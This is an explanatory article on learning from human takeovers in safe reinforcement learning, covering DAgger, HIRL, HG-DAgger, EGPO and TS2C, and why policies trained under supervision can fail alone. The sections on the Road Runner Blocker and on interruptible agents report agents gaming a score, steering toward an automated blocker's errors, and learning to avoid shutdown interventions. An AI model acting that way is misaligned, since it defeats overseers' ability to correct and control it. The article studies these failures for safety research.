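# Learning from human interventions in safe reinforcement learning, and why policies can fail when the interventions stop

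## What happens when a human can take over from a learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trying actions and receiving numerical scores for the results. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to avoid serious harm, in some versions even while it is still learning. One way to do this is to have a supervisor who watches the agent, takes control when danger is near and hands it back afterwards. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a driving lesson, in which the student steers until something risky happens and the instructor takes over. For example, a car might be learning to keep its lane with an instructor on board who has a second steering wheel.

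The instructor's interventions prevent accidents and give the car data to learn from. Even if they prevent every accident during the lessons, the car may still be unable to drive alone.

### The basic terms

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the standard definitions. A *state* $s$ is the situation at one moment, which for the car includes its position in the lane, heading, speed, and distance to the car in front. An *action* $a$ is what the agent does in that state, such as a steering command. The environment then produces a new state $s'$ and a *reward* $r$, a number that might be positive for progress along the lane and negative for touching the edge. A *policy* $\pi$ is the rule for choosing an action in each state.

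The agent aims for a large total reward over time rather than a large next reward. Researchers usually discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes the total, called the return, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$. The *value function* $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return if the agent starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. Similarly, $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. Both functions include later rewards, so a late penalty can count against an early mistake. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty of 1 that arrives fifteen steps after a careless turn lowers the value of that turn by about 0.86.

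Many agents also keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past transitions $(s, a, r, s')$ that they sample repeatedly. Because older versions of the policy generated these transitions, the learning method must be able to use data that the current policy did not generate. The buffer can therefore also include transitions recorded while the instructor was in control.

### Why trial and error is not enough

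In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) call an action catastrophic if the person in charge would never accept it, even at the start of training. Hitting a pedestrian is catastrophic, whereas driving slowly is just poor driving. An agent that starts without prior knowledge or a model of how the world responds cannot avoid all catastrophic actions. It can learn what happens when the car leaves the road only by driving off the road, or by doing something similar enough to generalize from. Raising the penalty does not help, because the agent learns about the penalty only by incurring it.

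There are only partial ways around this. The car could crash in a simulator first, but what it learns must transfer to real roads, and Saunders and colleagues doubt that anyone can simulate the people on those roads accurately enough. An agent with a good model of the world might predict a disaster it has never experienced, much as chemists avoid substances that nobody has ever been exposed to. But the agent would first have to learn that model from safe experience. The remaining option is to start from what the instructor already knows.

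### Copying the instructor

*Behavioural cloning* trains a policy to imitate an expert, using a record of the states the expert met and the action the expert took in each. It is ordinary supervised learning, like training a program to label photographs, and it needs no reward. Lane keeping was one of its first uses, in the 1980s.

A wrong steering command changes the next state, whereas a wrong label on one photograph has no effect on the next photograph. Suppose the cloned policy steers slightly too far right. The car is now nearer the edge than the instructor ever drove, so the recordings contain no example to copy, and the next command is likely to be worse. *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) describes this problem with a small drone in a forest. The pilots turned away from trees early, so most of the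 training images showed straight flight with trees off to the side. The cloned controller headed for trees at closer range than any pilot had, and the recordings held no examples of the hard turn it needed.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on how bad this compounding can get. Let $\epsilon$ be the clone's average error rate in the states that the expert meets, let the drive last $T$ steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Then the clone's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\epsilon$. Until its first mistake, the clone is in states that the expert could have reached, so the chance that it makes a first mistake during the drive is at most $T\epsilon$. After that mistake, every remaining step may go wrong, at a total cost of at most $T$. Multiplying the two gives the bound.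 For a drive of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is 10, whereas a program labelling 100 unrelated photographs with the same error rate would make 0.1 mistakes on average.

More recordings of good driving may not help an agent that learns by imitation. In a racing game whose track floats in space, Ross and colleagues found that training on more laps by a human expert did not make the agent fall off less often. The laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to get back from the edge.

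Quadratic growth is a worst case, though. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the growth can be linear in the length of the task. They assume that the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the learner uses one rule at every step, the set of candidate policies includes the expert's, and training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises the clone for giving the expert's action a low probability. They still think cloning is likely to be unstable in practice, and say that existing theory fails to explain when because its assumptions are too coarse.

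Small errors seem to matter more in steering, because a steering angle can take any value in a range. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems where small disturbances die out by themselves. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), the milder results do not apply to such systems, because they require the learner to be close to the expert by a measure it cannot satisfy when actions are continuous. The pessimistic theory probably describes a car keeping its lane better than the milder results do. That theory also shows that expert data with good coverage of the possible states keeps errors from compounding, even in unstable systems.

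### DAgger, and what it asks of a human

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) gets that coverage by collecting data in the states the learner reaches. The expert drives first, and the program fits a policy to the recording. Then the learner drives, and the expert labels every state it reaches with the right action. The program adds these labels to all the earlier data, fits a new policy and repeats. If the car drifts to the edge, the data now includes the right action there. In the racing game, the falls stopped after fifteen rounds of one lap each.

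DAgger's guarantee replaces $T^2\epsilon$ with roughly $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error over the states collected in training and $u$ is the largest increase in total loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert drives from then on. If an instructor can bring the car back to the middle of the lane within a second or two, $u$ is small and the improvement is large. But $u$ can be as large as $T$ if one wrong action sends the car off a bridge, and then the advantage disappears.

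At each step, the full algorithm also chooses at random who acts, executing the expert's action with probability $\beta$ and the learner's otherwise, and $\beta$ shrinks from round to round. The expert's actions help at first because early policies are poor and would otherwise fill the data with situations that a better policy will never reach. In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, halving $\beta$ every round worked slightly better than handing over completely to the learner after the first round. The expert in that game was a planning program, which is unaffected by random switches of control at every step.

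DAgger chooses at random, at each time step, whether the expert or the learner has control, which makes steering difficult for a human expert. In their driving experiments, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, started $\beta$, the expert's probability of having control, at 0.85 and multiplied it by 0.85 after each round. In a car that takes ten commands a second, an instructor would then have about a one in five chance of keeping control for a full second in the first round, and about three in ten thousand by the fifth. The car responds to the instructor only some of the time, so the steering seems to lag. People overcorrect when controls lag, as pilots are known to do, and the learner copies the overcorrections. Kelly and colleagues saw DAgger become unstable in its later rounds and suspect this cause, but their experiment did not isolate it.

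Setting $\beta$ to zero removes the coin toss, but it also leaves the instructor without feedback, because the car never carries out their commands. Pilots who labelled the drone's flights this way turned too hard and reacted late. The researchers added a line on the screen to show roughly where each command would have taken the drone, and let the pilots label a replay at a third of the speed. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) had ten people teach a robot to separate one object from a cluster. After 60 trajectories, policies trained on after-the-fact labels succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 60% for policies trained on direct demonstrations. This is good evidence against labelling without control, while the case against random switching rests more on what engineers know about pilots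 and delayed controls.

### One step of a takeover

Alternatively, the instructor can take control for whole stretches, starting when there is danger. Suppose the car is drifting right and the learner's policy proposes to hold the wheel straight. A *gate*, which in the simplest case is the instructor's own judgement, determines who is in control. Here the instructor grips the wheel and turns left, so the car executes that action instead of the learner's proposal. The car moves to a new state, and the system records the rejected proposal, the instructor's action, the reward, or all of them. The instructor lets go when the car is safely back in the lane.

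With $g(s) = 1$ when the supervisor is in control and $g(s) = 0$ when the learner is, the driver during training is the *mixed policy*

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(s) = g(s)\,\pi_{\text{sup}}(s) + (1 - g(s))\,\pi_{\text{learner}}(s).$$

One term of the sum is always zero, so the sum selects one of the two steering angles instead of averaging them. DAgger also fits the formula, with a random coin flip as the gate. Some gates depend on the proposed action as well as the state, so $g(s)$ becomes $g(s,a)$. For example, when the learner is driving close behind another car, such a gate would let it brake but not accelerate. A human gate cannot protect against danger that develops faster than the person can notice it and react.

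In *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018) built a simple takeover system for a simulated drone that had to land on a small platform. A person first demonstrated the landing, then watched a policy trained to imitate those demonstrations and held down a trigger to override it. The program added the corrections to the training data and updated the policy immediately. The resulting policies landed better than policies trained on demonstrations alone and needed 32% less data on average, because a person who intervenes provides data only for the part of the flight that was going wrong.

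### What an intervention can teach

When the instructor pulls the drifting car to the left, the agent can learn that holding the wheel straight was unacceptable at that point, that turning left by a certain amount was the right response, and that what the car did over the previous few seconds, perhaps entering the bend too fast, led to trouble.

An intervention can tell a learner that its command was wrong, how to recover, and that its earlier actions led to the problem, but a learner can use one of these signals and miss the others. A rejection alone rules out one command without showing which other command is right. A correction shows how to recover from danger but not how to avoid it, so a car that learned only from corrections might drift and recover indefinitely. Blame for the earlier actions is the hardest to assign because nobody marks when things began to go wrong. The learner has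 to work that out, usually with a value function.

The three main methods learn from different parts of an intervention. HIRL, from Saunders and colleagues, relies mainly on the human's rejection of an action, which it uses as a penalty for the agent and as a training label for a program that later does the blocking in the human's place. HG-DAgger, from Kelly and colleagues, relies on the correction, and trains the next policy on the actions the human took while in control. EGPO, from Peng and colleagues, uses the rejection, the correction and the takeover itself. In states where the supervisor took over, it lowers the estimated value of the learner's own actions and raises that of the supervisor's. It also trains a second value function to predict future takeovers, so that the earlier actions that led to a takeover are penalised too.

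### Safe in the lesson, safe alone

Safety during training depends on the mixed policy of learner and expert, while safety afterwards depends on the learner's policy alone. If the expert notices every danger in time and always steers well, training is safe however badly the learner drives. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, the mixed policy matched the expert's success rate at the very beginning of training, when the learner could hardly drive and the expert was intervening most often. Their safety theorem bounds the failures of the mixed policy but not those of the learner. To measure the learner, they ran it without the expert on roads it had not trained on.

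Many of these experiments use a program as the supervisor instead of a person. Peng and colleagues' main expert was a driving policy that they had trained beforehand for much longer than the learner, and a human took its place only in a preliminary test on a single map. A program is practical because it can supervise hundreds of thousands of steps and lets other researchers repeat the experiment exactly. But unlike a human instructor, a trained policy reacts instantly, judges the same situation the same way every time, and can assign a probability to any action the learner proposes. EGPO's gate uses that probability to decide when to step in. Success with a trained policy as supervisor is therefore good evidence about the learning method, but much weaker evidence that a person could fill the same role.

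## How can a system learn when a takeover is needed?

A human gate requires a person to watch every step, including the great majority at which nothing goes wrong. EGPO's switch avoids this by using a trained expert policy, but many tasks have no such policy. A system can instead record when a person takes over and learn to predict those takeovers. HIRL learns from the person's decisions to block an action. HG-DAgger measures how uncertain the learner's policy was when the person took control.

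### Training a program to block

Saunders and colleagues tested Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning (HIRL) on three Atari games and defined one outcome in each as catastrophic. These were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, shooting one's own defensive barriers in *Space Invaders*, and losing a life on the first level in *Road Runner*.

For the first 4.5 hours, an untrained agent plays a slowed-down version of the game while a person checks every frame. If the agent proposes a catastrophic action $a$ in state $s$, the person blocks it and sends a safe action to the game, and the agent receives a penalty instead of the reward. The program stores every pair $(s, a)$, labeled by whether the person blocked it.

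The researchers then pause the game and train the *Blocker*, an image-recognition network that takes the screen and the proposed action and estimates how likely the person would be to block it. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the Blocker stops the action. Missing a catastrophe is far worse than stopping a harmless move, so the threshold can start very low and rise only until the agent can learn the game. The person then leaves, and the game runs at full speed for 12 to 24 hours. The Blocker has to stay on permanently, because agents that were penalized but not blocked never entirely stopped causing catastrophes.

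The Blocker also needs a replacement for each action it blocks, and simple rules were enough here. In *Pong* it moved the paddle up, and in *Space Invaders* it kept the agent's move but removed the shot. In *Road Runner* the agent had to choose again until the Blocker allowed an action. Such rules work only for catastrophes that Saunders and colleagues call *locally avoidable*, meaning that the right action at the last moment still prevents them. Losing a point in *Pong* is often unavoidable by then, because the decisive mistake came hundreds of frames earlier. Similarly, a driver drifting towards the kerb can still steer away, but one who has entered an icy bend too fast may be unable to prevent a crash.

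Without oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With HIRL, they caused none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders* and still learned to play well. The *Pong* Blocker also prevented every catastrophe by agents that had played no part in its training, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. In *Road Runner*, HIRL cut deaths fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but that still leaves about a hundred deaths per million frames.

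### How the Road Runner Blocker failed

An earlier *Road Runner* Blocker did much worse. Deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames the death rate climbed almost to the level of an agent with no oversight.

The cause was a quirk in the game's scoring. An agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where it earns more points than it would on the harder second level. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but the agent eventually began to run along the top of the screen to the right corner and wait there for the Coyote, the character that chases it. The Blocker presumably misjudged that position because it looks different from the rest of the game.

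Saunders and colleagues reviewed the 20,000 frames of training data, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Relabelling added no new pictures of the corner, so errors in the original labels must have contributed to the problem, along with the unfamiliar position.

This is a distribution shift for the Blocker. The Blocker stayed the same, but the agent it supervised changed and began to propose actions in situations that the Blocker's training data did not cover. A cloned driving policy, by contrast, drifts into unfamiliar states through its own mistakes. The agent's learning also makes the Blocker's shift worse than chance would, because the agent is penalised for every dangerous action that the Blocker catches and may earn points from one that it misses. Training therefore steers the agent towards the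 Blocker's errors. Saunders and colleagues suggest having the person label more data as the agent's behaviour shifts, which would help but add to the human labour.

### What the labels cost

Saunders and colleagues estimate that labour with a short formula:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}.$$

Here $C$ is the total time a person spends watching, $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time per label, $\rho$ is the number of observations per catastrophic observation, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In *Pong*, a label took 0.8 seconds, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the Blocker needed 120 catastrophic examples, so $C$ was 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

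The ratio was that low only because an untrained agent tries the forbidden move constantly. Once the agent had learned to avoid it, after 200,000 frames, $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. The better an agent behaves, the longer someone must watch it to collect enough examples to train the gate. If the researchers had started with an agent that already avoided the move this well, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days, even though the rule was simply to stay away from the bottom of the screen.

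The problem was milder in *Space Invaders*. After the person blocked shots at the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of that barrier and for many episodes never went under the other two barriers. The researchers estimated that waiting for enough examples would have taken 70 hours of labelling, so they started some episodes in the centre or on the right. Putting the agent near danger is an efficient way to collect examples in a game, but on a road it would mean driving towards hazards.

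Calling the person only when the agent nears danger or enters an unfamiliar situation would also save labour. But then the program that makes the call must detect every new kind of catastrophe, and it needs a way to measure how unfamiliar a situation is.

### HG-DAgger and the measurement of doubt

HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) includes such a measure, although a person still decides when to take over throughout training. In experiments by Kelly and colleagues, a car had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. The expert took the wheel when they judged that the car had left the set of safe states, and the program recorded the expert's actions only during these recoveries. Each policy started from 10,000 labels of ordinary expert driving and went through five further rounds of about 2,000 labels each. The last round produced fewer because the expert seldom had to take over by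 then.

The learner is an ensemble, a group of neural networks that all propose a steering angle and a speed for the same observation $o$. Where the training data is plentiful the networks tend to agree, and where it is thin they tend to differ. Kelly and colleagues define the learner's *doubt* as

$$d(o) = \lVert \operatorname{diag}(C) \rVert_2,$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the networks' outputs. With two outputs, this is the square root of the sum of the squared variances of steering and speed. They expect high doubt to signal danger for two reasons: the learner has had little practice in such places, and experts tend to keep away from places that are risky in themselves.

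The program logs its doubt at every takeover and sets the threshold $\tau$ to the mean of the last quarter of the log. It uses the later takeovers because the policies that led to them more closely resemble the final policy. States with doubt below $\tau$ form the estimated safe set.

In simulation, Kelly and colleagues started the finished policy from similar positions inside and outside this set. When it started inside, it had 0.6 collisions per kilometre, compared with 7.5 when it started outside. It left the road 0.6 times per kilometre from inside starts and 12.1 times from outside starts, and the departures from inside starts lasted less than half as long. So doubt is informative about risk, at least for this policy on this kind of road.

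Kelly and colleagues also trained policies on a real car, with simulated obstacles and a safety driver on board, and tested them without the expert's help on five obstacle layouts. The HG-DAgger policy never collided or left the road. The DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, and the behavioural clone collided once and left the road six times. The researchers warn that so little data limits the statistical significance, and they treat the result only as a reason for further tests. The DAgger policy and the clone each drove about a kilometre. Over that distance, a policy that averages one collision per kilometre would have no collisions about 37% of the time, so the comparison with DAgger is very weak evidence of a real difference. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the clone's six road departures.

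Kelly and colleagues used the threshold only to assess the finished policy and left its use as an automatic gate to future work. The threshold would need to change for that use because $\tau$ is an average. Some of the logged takeovers happened at lower doubt, and a gate set at $\tau$ would have missed them. HIRL sets its threshold to avoid any misses, even if that causes false alarms.

A gate that requests a takeover when networks disagree can also miss dangers that have nothing to do with unfamiliarity. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows an example from a simulated drive. When the car in front suddenly turned right, the networks agreed, so the gate did not request a takeover. Later it requested one unnecessarily, on a curve that the learner could already handle.

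Their alternative, AIM, learns a value function that scores the expert's actions at −1 and the learner's at +1 wherever the two differ by more than a set amount. It passes these scores back to earlier steps, so the system can ask for help before the mistake. As the learner improves, fewer of its actions differ from the expert's, so the system asks for help less often. With expert attention limited to 2,000 steps, policies trained with AIM succeeded on 82% of test drives, compared with 60% and 58% for two gates that rely on disagreement. The experts in these experiments were trained policies. They supervised the opening drives throughout and took over whenever the learner's action differed enough from their own.

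### When do people take over?

People may not behave like that. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight participants supervise a simulated robot arm on three tasks, which gave 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. For each task, the researchers also trained a reference policy and value functions to estimate how good any action was and how close the robot was to its goal.

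The robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as its other actions, which suggests that people weren't reacting to single bad actions. Progress over the preceding steps did differ, measured as $V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k})$, where $V^*$ is the reference value function and $k$ is a number of steps. People took over after $V^*$ had levelled off or fallen. On data held back for testing, a model based on stalled progress caught 61% of takeovers, and 17.5% of its alarms were correct. A model based on bad actions caught 45%, with 11% of its alarms correct. The progress model still missed 39% of takeovers, which falls far short of what HIRL requires of its Blocker.

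The corrections were poor as well. The researchers estimated that a corrective action left the robot, on average, 3.16 times as many steps from its goal as the best available action would have. For full demonstrations the figure was 1.91. About 30% of the takeovers left the robot further from its goal than before. This is a problem for HG-DAgger, which copies corrections as if they were expert driving. Q-OIL instead gives the agent a small bonus for the steps a person controlled, as a hint about where to explore. It keeps a second value function without the bonus, so that the bonus does not spread back to the mistakes that led to the takeover. In tests with people and real robots, Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50% higher than those of competing methods.

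This finding may apply less well to safety. The participants were supposed to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress, so the study's design may partly explain the result. The supervisor can also wait when a robot arm fumbles a grasp, because nobody is harmed. A driving instructor who sees a pedestrian step into the road will probably not wait for progress to stall.

But people do take over late in driving tasks. Zhu, Meger and Dudek observed this in a simulated traffic study, reported in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026). Supervisors reacted too slowly, held back to see whether the car would recover, and sometimes took control when a crash was already unavoidable. Late takeovers show the learner only last-moment recoveries. To measure the effect of delay, the researchers trained HG-DAgger on a simulated walking robot, using equal amounts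 of data from a programmed supervisor with short or long delays. The paper's measure of failed runs rose from 2.14 with short delays to 6.69 with long ones.

Data from production cars in three Chinese cities supports the same conclusion. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected 11,162 recordings of drivers taking over from a driving model, some too late and some unnecessarily. They tested the original and updated models in scenes reconstructed from other takeovers. The original model succeeded in 70.9% of them, and a model trained to copy the drivers succeeded in 75.3%. A third model reached 81.6%. To train it, the researchers moved the drivers' corrections up to 2.5 seconds earlier, added variations of the model's own plans, and used a learned scoring program to decide when one of these variations should replace the recorded driving. Success dropped to 75%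 or less when they moved the corrections only half a second earlier or left out the varied plans.

### Gates that learn alongside the policy

Some recent gates for robot arms intervene when progress stalls. The gate in *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares the recent rise in estimated value with an expected rate and intervenes when the shortfall persists. A single low value does not trigger it, because values often dip briefly while a robot aligns or regrasps an object. People controlled 14.6% of the training steps, compared with 34.3% under HIL-SERL, in which a human operator makes all the corrections. The final policies also succeeded more often (88% compared with 81%).

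The researchers trained that gate in advance and then left it fixed, as Saunders and colleagues did with the Blocker, so it can become outdated as the policy changes. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the gate and the policy together. The gate repeatedly chooses between the learner's policy, a controller that steers back towards a successful demonstration, and a hand-written program for the task. It learns from the results which choice works best, with a small penalty for each use of assistance. Such a gate could keep choosing assistance and so get no evidence that the policy had improved. The system therefore regularly makes the policy act alone for a while, and lengthens these trials when the policy keeps up with the demonstration.

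On five real tasks, the trained policies succeeded 89.7% of the time, and people controlled only 0.77% of the training steps. Some form of assistance was still in control for 56% of the steps, so the system reduced human work by automating supervision rather than eliminating it. In a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training, while its success rate when acting alone rose from zero to 88%. A gate that chose at random with fixed probabilities led to 75% success on that task. Lin and colleagues did not test the contribution of the solo trials separately.

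People kept an emergency override throughout and used it mostly early in training, when the policy could still enter unsafe states. A gate that learns from results needs some bad results to learn from. That is acceptable when the failure is a robot dropping a ring, but not when it is one of the catastrophes that Saunders and colleagues wanted to prevent from the first step.

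## Why can a policy fail once the interventions stop?

A policy that was safe under supervision can fail on its own for three reasons. The learner may lack experience of the situations that the supervisor always handled. Training may have attributed the results of the supervisor's rescues to the learner's own actions. Or the learner may have learned to avoid a danger and later forgotten how.

### Missing experience

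In a hypothetical example, a car can be in five positions, numbered from 0 (the middle of the lane) to 4 (a crash). At positions 0, 1 and 2, the learner moves the car one position outward with probability 0.1. Otherwise it moves the car one position inward, or keeps it at 0 if it is already there. At position 3, the supervisor takes over and returns the car to 0.

Getting from 0 to 1 takes 10 steps on average, since the chance is one in ten at each step. Getting from 1 to 2 takes 100, because nine attempts in ten send the car back to 0 and it has to reach 1 again. Getting from 2 to 3 takes 910, for the same reason. The supervisor therefore intervenes about once every 1,020 steps, and the car never crashes.

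When the supervisor leaves, the outcome depends on what the learner does at position 3, where it has never been in control. Suppose one learner has learned nothing about position 3 and moves outward there with probability 0.5. It visits position 3 twice on average, including the visit that ends in a crash, and needs 910 steps to return there from position 2. It crashes after about 1,930 steps. If a learner has instead picked up the recovery, perhaps by copying the supervisor's corrections as in HG-DAgger, and moves outward at position 3 with probability 0.1, it makes ten visits on average and crashes after about 9,220 steps.

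Over 100,000 supervised steps, each learner would need about 98 takeovers and have no crashes, so their supervised records are identical. If they drove alone for as long, restarting in the middle after each crash, the first would crash about 52 times and even the second would crash about 11 times.

A log of rejected actions would distinguish the two learners, because one would have proposed moving outward in about half of the takeovers and the other in a tenth. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, recommends recording proposed and executed actions separately. The survey also counts a task as assisted if a person intervened at any point, even if the robot finished it alone.

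### How far apart can training and solo driving be?

Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, proved a limit on the distribution shift between supervised and solo driving. Let $d_{\text{mix}}$ be the state distribution of the mixed policy and $d_{\text{learner}}$ that of the learner alone, with later steps discounted by $\gamma$. Their Theorem 3.2, in the notation used earlier, is

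$$\lVert d_{\text{mix}} - d_{\text{learner}} \rVert_1 \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\text{mix}}}\big[\, g(s)\, \lVert \pi_{\text{sup}}(\cdot \mid s) - \pi_{\text{learner}}(\cdot \mid s) \rVert_1 \big].$$

The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions, which is 0 if they are the same and 2 if they do not overlap. The average is over all steps, but only takeovers contribute, because at every other step $g(s)$ is 0 and the mixed policy is the learner's own. The factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is there because one different action could change every later state.

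In behavioural cloning the supervisor drives the whole time, so disagreement at any step adds to the bound. Takeovers improve on that in principle, but the bound can still be very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor multiplying the disagreement is 99. If the supervisor takes over on 1% of steps and disagrees completely with the learner there, the bound is $99 \times 0.01 \times 2 = 1.98$, when the largest possible gap is 2. A bound this loose is consistent with failure but doesn't imply it, since the learner might drive almost exactly as the mixed policy did or end up in entirely different places.

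A policy can also have a small bound and still be unsafe. In the lane example, the bound is at most about 0.2 for both learners because neither can make the supervisor's jump from position 3 to the middle, but one learner crashes almost five times as often as the other. Discounting also makes the measure insensitive to late crashes. With $\gamma = 0.99$, everything after the first 1,000 steps carries less than a ten-thousandth of the total weight. The bound would be zero if the supervisor never took over, since training and solo driving would be equally dangerous.

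### A gate that compares values

Fewer takeovers make the bound smaller, so Xue and colleagues designed a method, TS2C, that takes over less often. EGPO's gate takes over when the expert would be unlikely to choose the learner's action. Suppose the learner tries to overtake a slow vehicle, but a cautious expert would follow it. A gate that requires agreement with the expert will prevent the learner from ever overtaking, even if overtaking is safe and faster.

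TS2C's gate takes over when

$$V_{\text{sup}}(s) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{learner}}}\big[Q_{\text{sup}}(s,a)\big] > \varepsilon.$$

The left side is the expected loss if the learner chooses one action and the supervisor drives from then on. Ten networks estimate these values after training on 50,000 steps of the supervisor's driving, with random noise added to reach more states. The gate also switches control to the supervisor when the ten estimates vary too much. The learner loses one point of reward on the step before each takeover, which discourages actions that lead to one.

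One weakness is that the gate rates mistakes as if the supervisor will drive afterwards. A mistake that the supervisor could easily repair counts as minor, even if the learner could not repair it alone. In the lane example, drifting from position 2 to position 3 would count as very minor.

Xue and colleagues trained learners with TS2C and EGPO on 100 simulated road scenes and tested them on 50 others, using supervisors of high, medium and low skill. TS2C converged within 200,000 steps with every supervisor, and its learners scored higher than the imperfect supervisors on the test scenes. EGPO's learners did much worse with the two weaker supervisors. TS2C's takeover rate fell quickly, while EGPO's stayed high.

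EGPO's learner did very badly with a supervisor whose choices were less random. That supervisor gave a low probability to almost any action but its own, so the gate often handed it control, and Xue and colleagues blame the resulting distribution shift. This is plausible, but they compared scores and takeover rates, not state distributions. TS2C also did poorly when they gave it a gate based on agreement, so the choice of gate matters. However, such a gate also stops the learner from trying anything better than the supervisor's driving, which could explain the poor scores without any distribution shift.

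### Credit for rescues

A learner can also meet a dangerous situation often and learn the wrong thing from it. Suppose that at position 3 the learner proposes to move outward and the supervisor puts the car back in the middle. If the system stores the learner's proposal with the result of the supervisor's action, then in the data, moving outward at the edge of the lane will appear to lead safely to the middle.

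In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) analysed this problem for a supervisor program that replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Many unsafe actions lead to the same replacement, so they all receive the same reward. A value function that has learned this accurately gives them all the same value, so the learner has no reason to prefer a slightly unsafe action to a very unsafe one. In a simplified quadrotor task, a policy trained without the supervisor program reached the best safe action, but when the program was used, the policy's own proposals never became safe. An inaccurate value function may do better here, because its errors can give these unsafe actions different values.

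This is acceptable if the supervisor stays. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) shows that a learner converges to the best policy that respects the safety limits when it is trained with a program that prevents every violation and otherwise interferes as little as possible. But the guarantee holds only for the learner and the program together. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) warn that the learner may come to depend on the program and perform badly without it.

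The problem also appears in earlier research on switching off robots. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time the robot is outside, it rains, and a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes. It avoids these interventions because they reduce its reward, but it may learn to rely on interventions that help it. In the lane example, driving from position 2 back to the middle takes at least two steps, and so does drifting to position 3 and waiting for the supervisor.

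### Proposed or executed action?

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, worked out which learning rules are affected. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of states, actions and rewards, and add $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that action $a$ is executed in state $s$ when the learner's policy is $\pi$. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. Without a supervisor, $P_A$ is the learner's policy, and with takeovers it is the mixed policy.

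*Q-learning*, a common algorithm, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action and updates it after each step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right].$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. If $a$ is the executed action, the result of steering left counts as evidence about steering left, whether the learner or the supervisor chose it. The update also values the next state $s'$ by the best action available there, regardless of what the supervisor would do. The supervisor's decisions therefore do not appear in the equation that the estimates must satisfy. Langlois and Everitt proved that the estimates converge to the correct values for the same task without a supervisor, so in theory the learner ends up with the best policy for driving alone.

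If the same algorithm stores the proposed action instead, it treats the supervisor as part of the environment, so it learns the right values for a road on which somebody always intervenes at position 3.

*Sarsa*, a closely related algorithm, replaces the maximum in the formula with the value of the next action. If the supervisor chooses that action, Sarsa learns that position 3 is reasonably good, because a rescue always follows. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by drawing the next action for the update from the learner's own policy, even if the car never executes it. Sarsa then ignores the overrides as well.

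These proofs require every action to be executed in every state infinitely often. A supervisor who always blocks the outward move at position 3 breaks that condition. The learner never gets data about the move, so its value stays at the starting guess or, in a neural network, is whatever the network extrapolates from other data. Suppose every value starts at zero and the car loses a point for each step of the drive. Every action the car has executed then has a negative value, while the blocked move still has a value of zero and looks best. Random exploration does not help, because the supervisor blocks the exploratory moves too.

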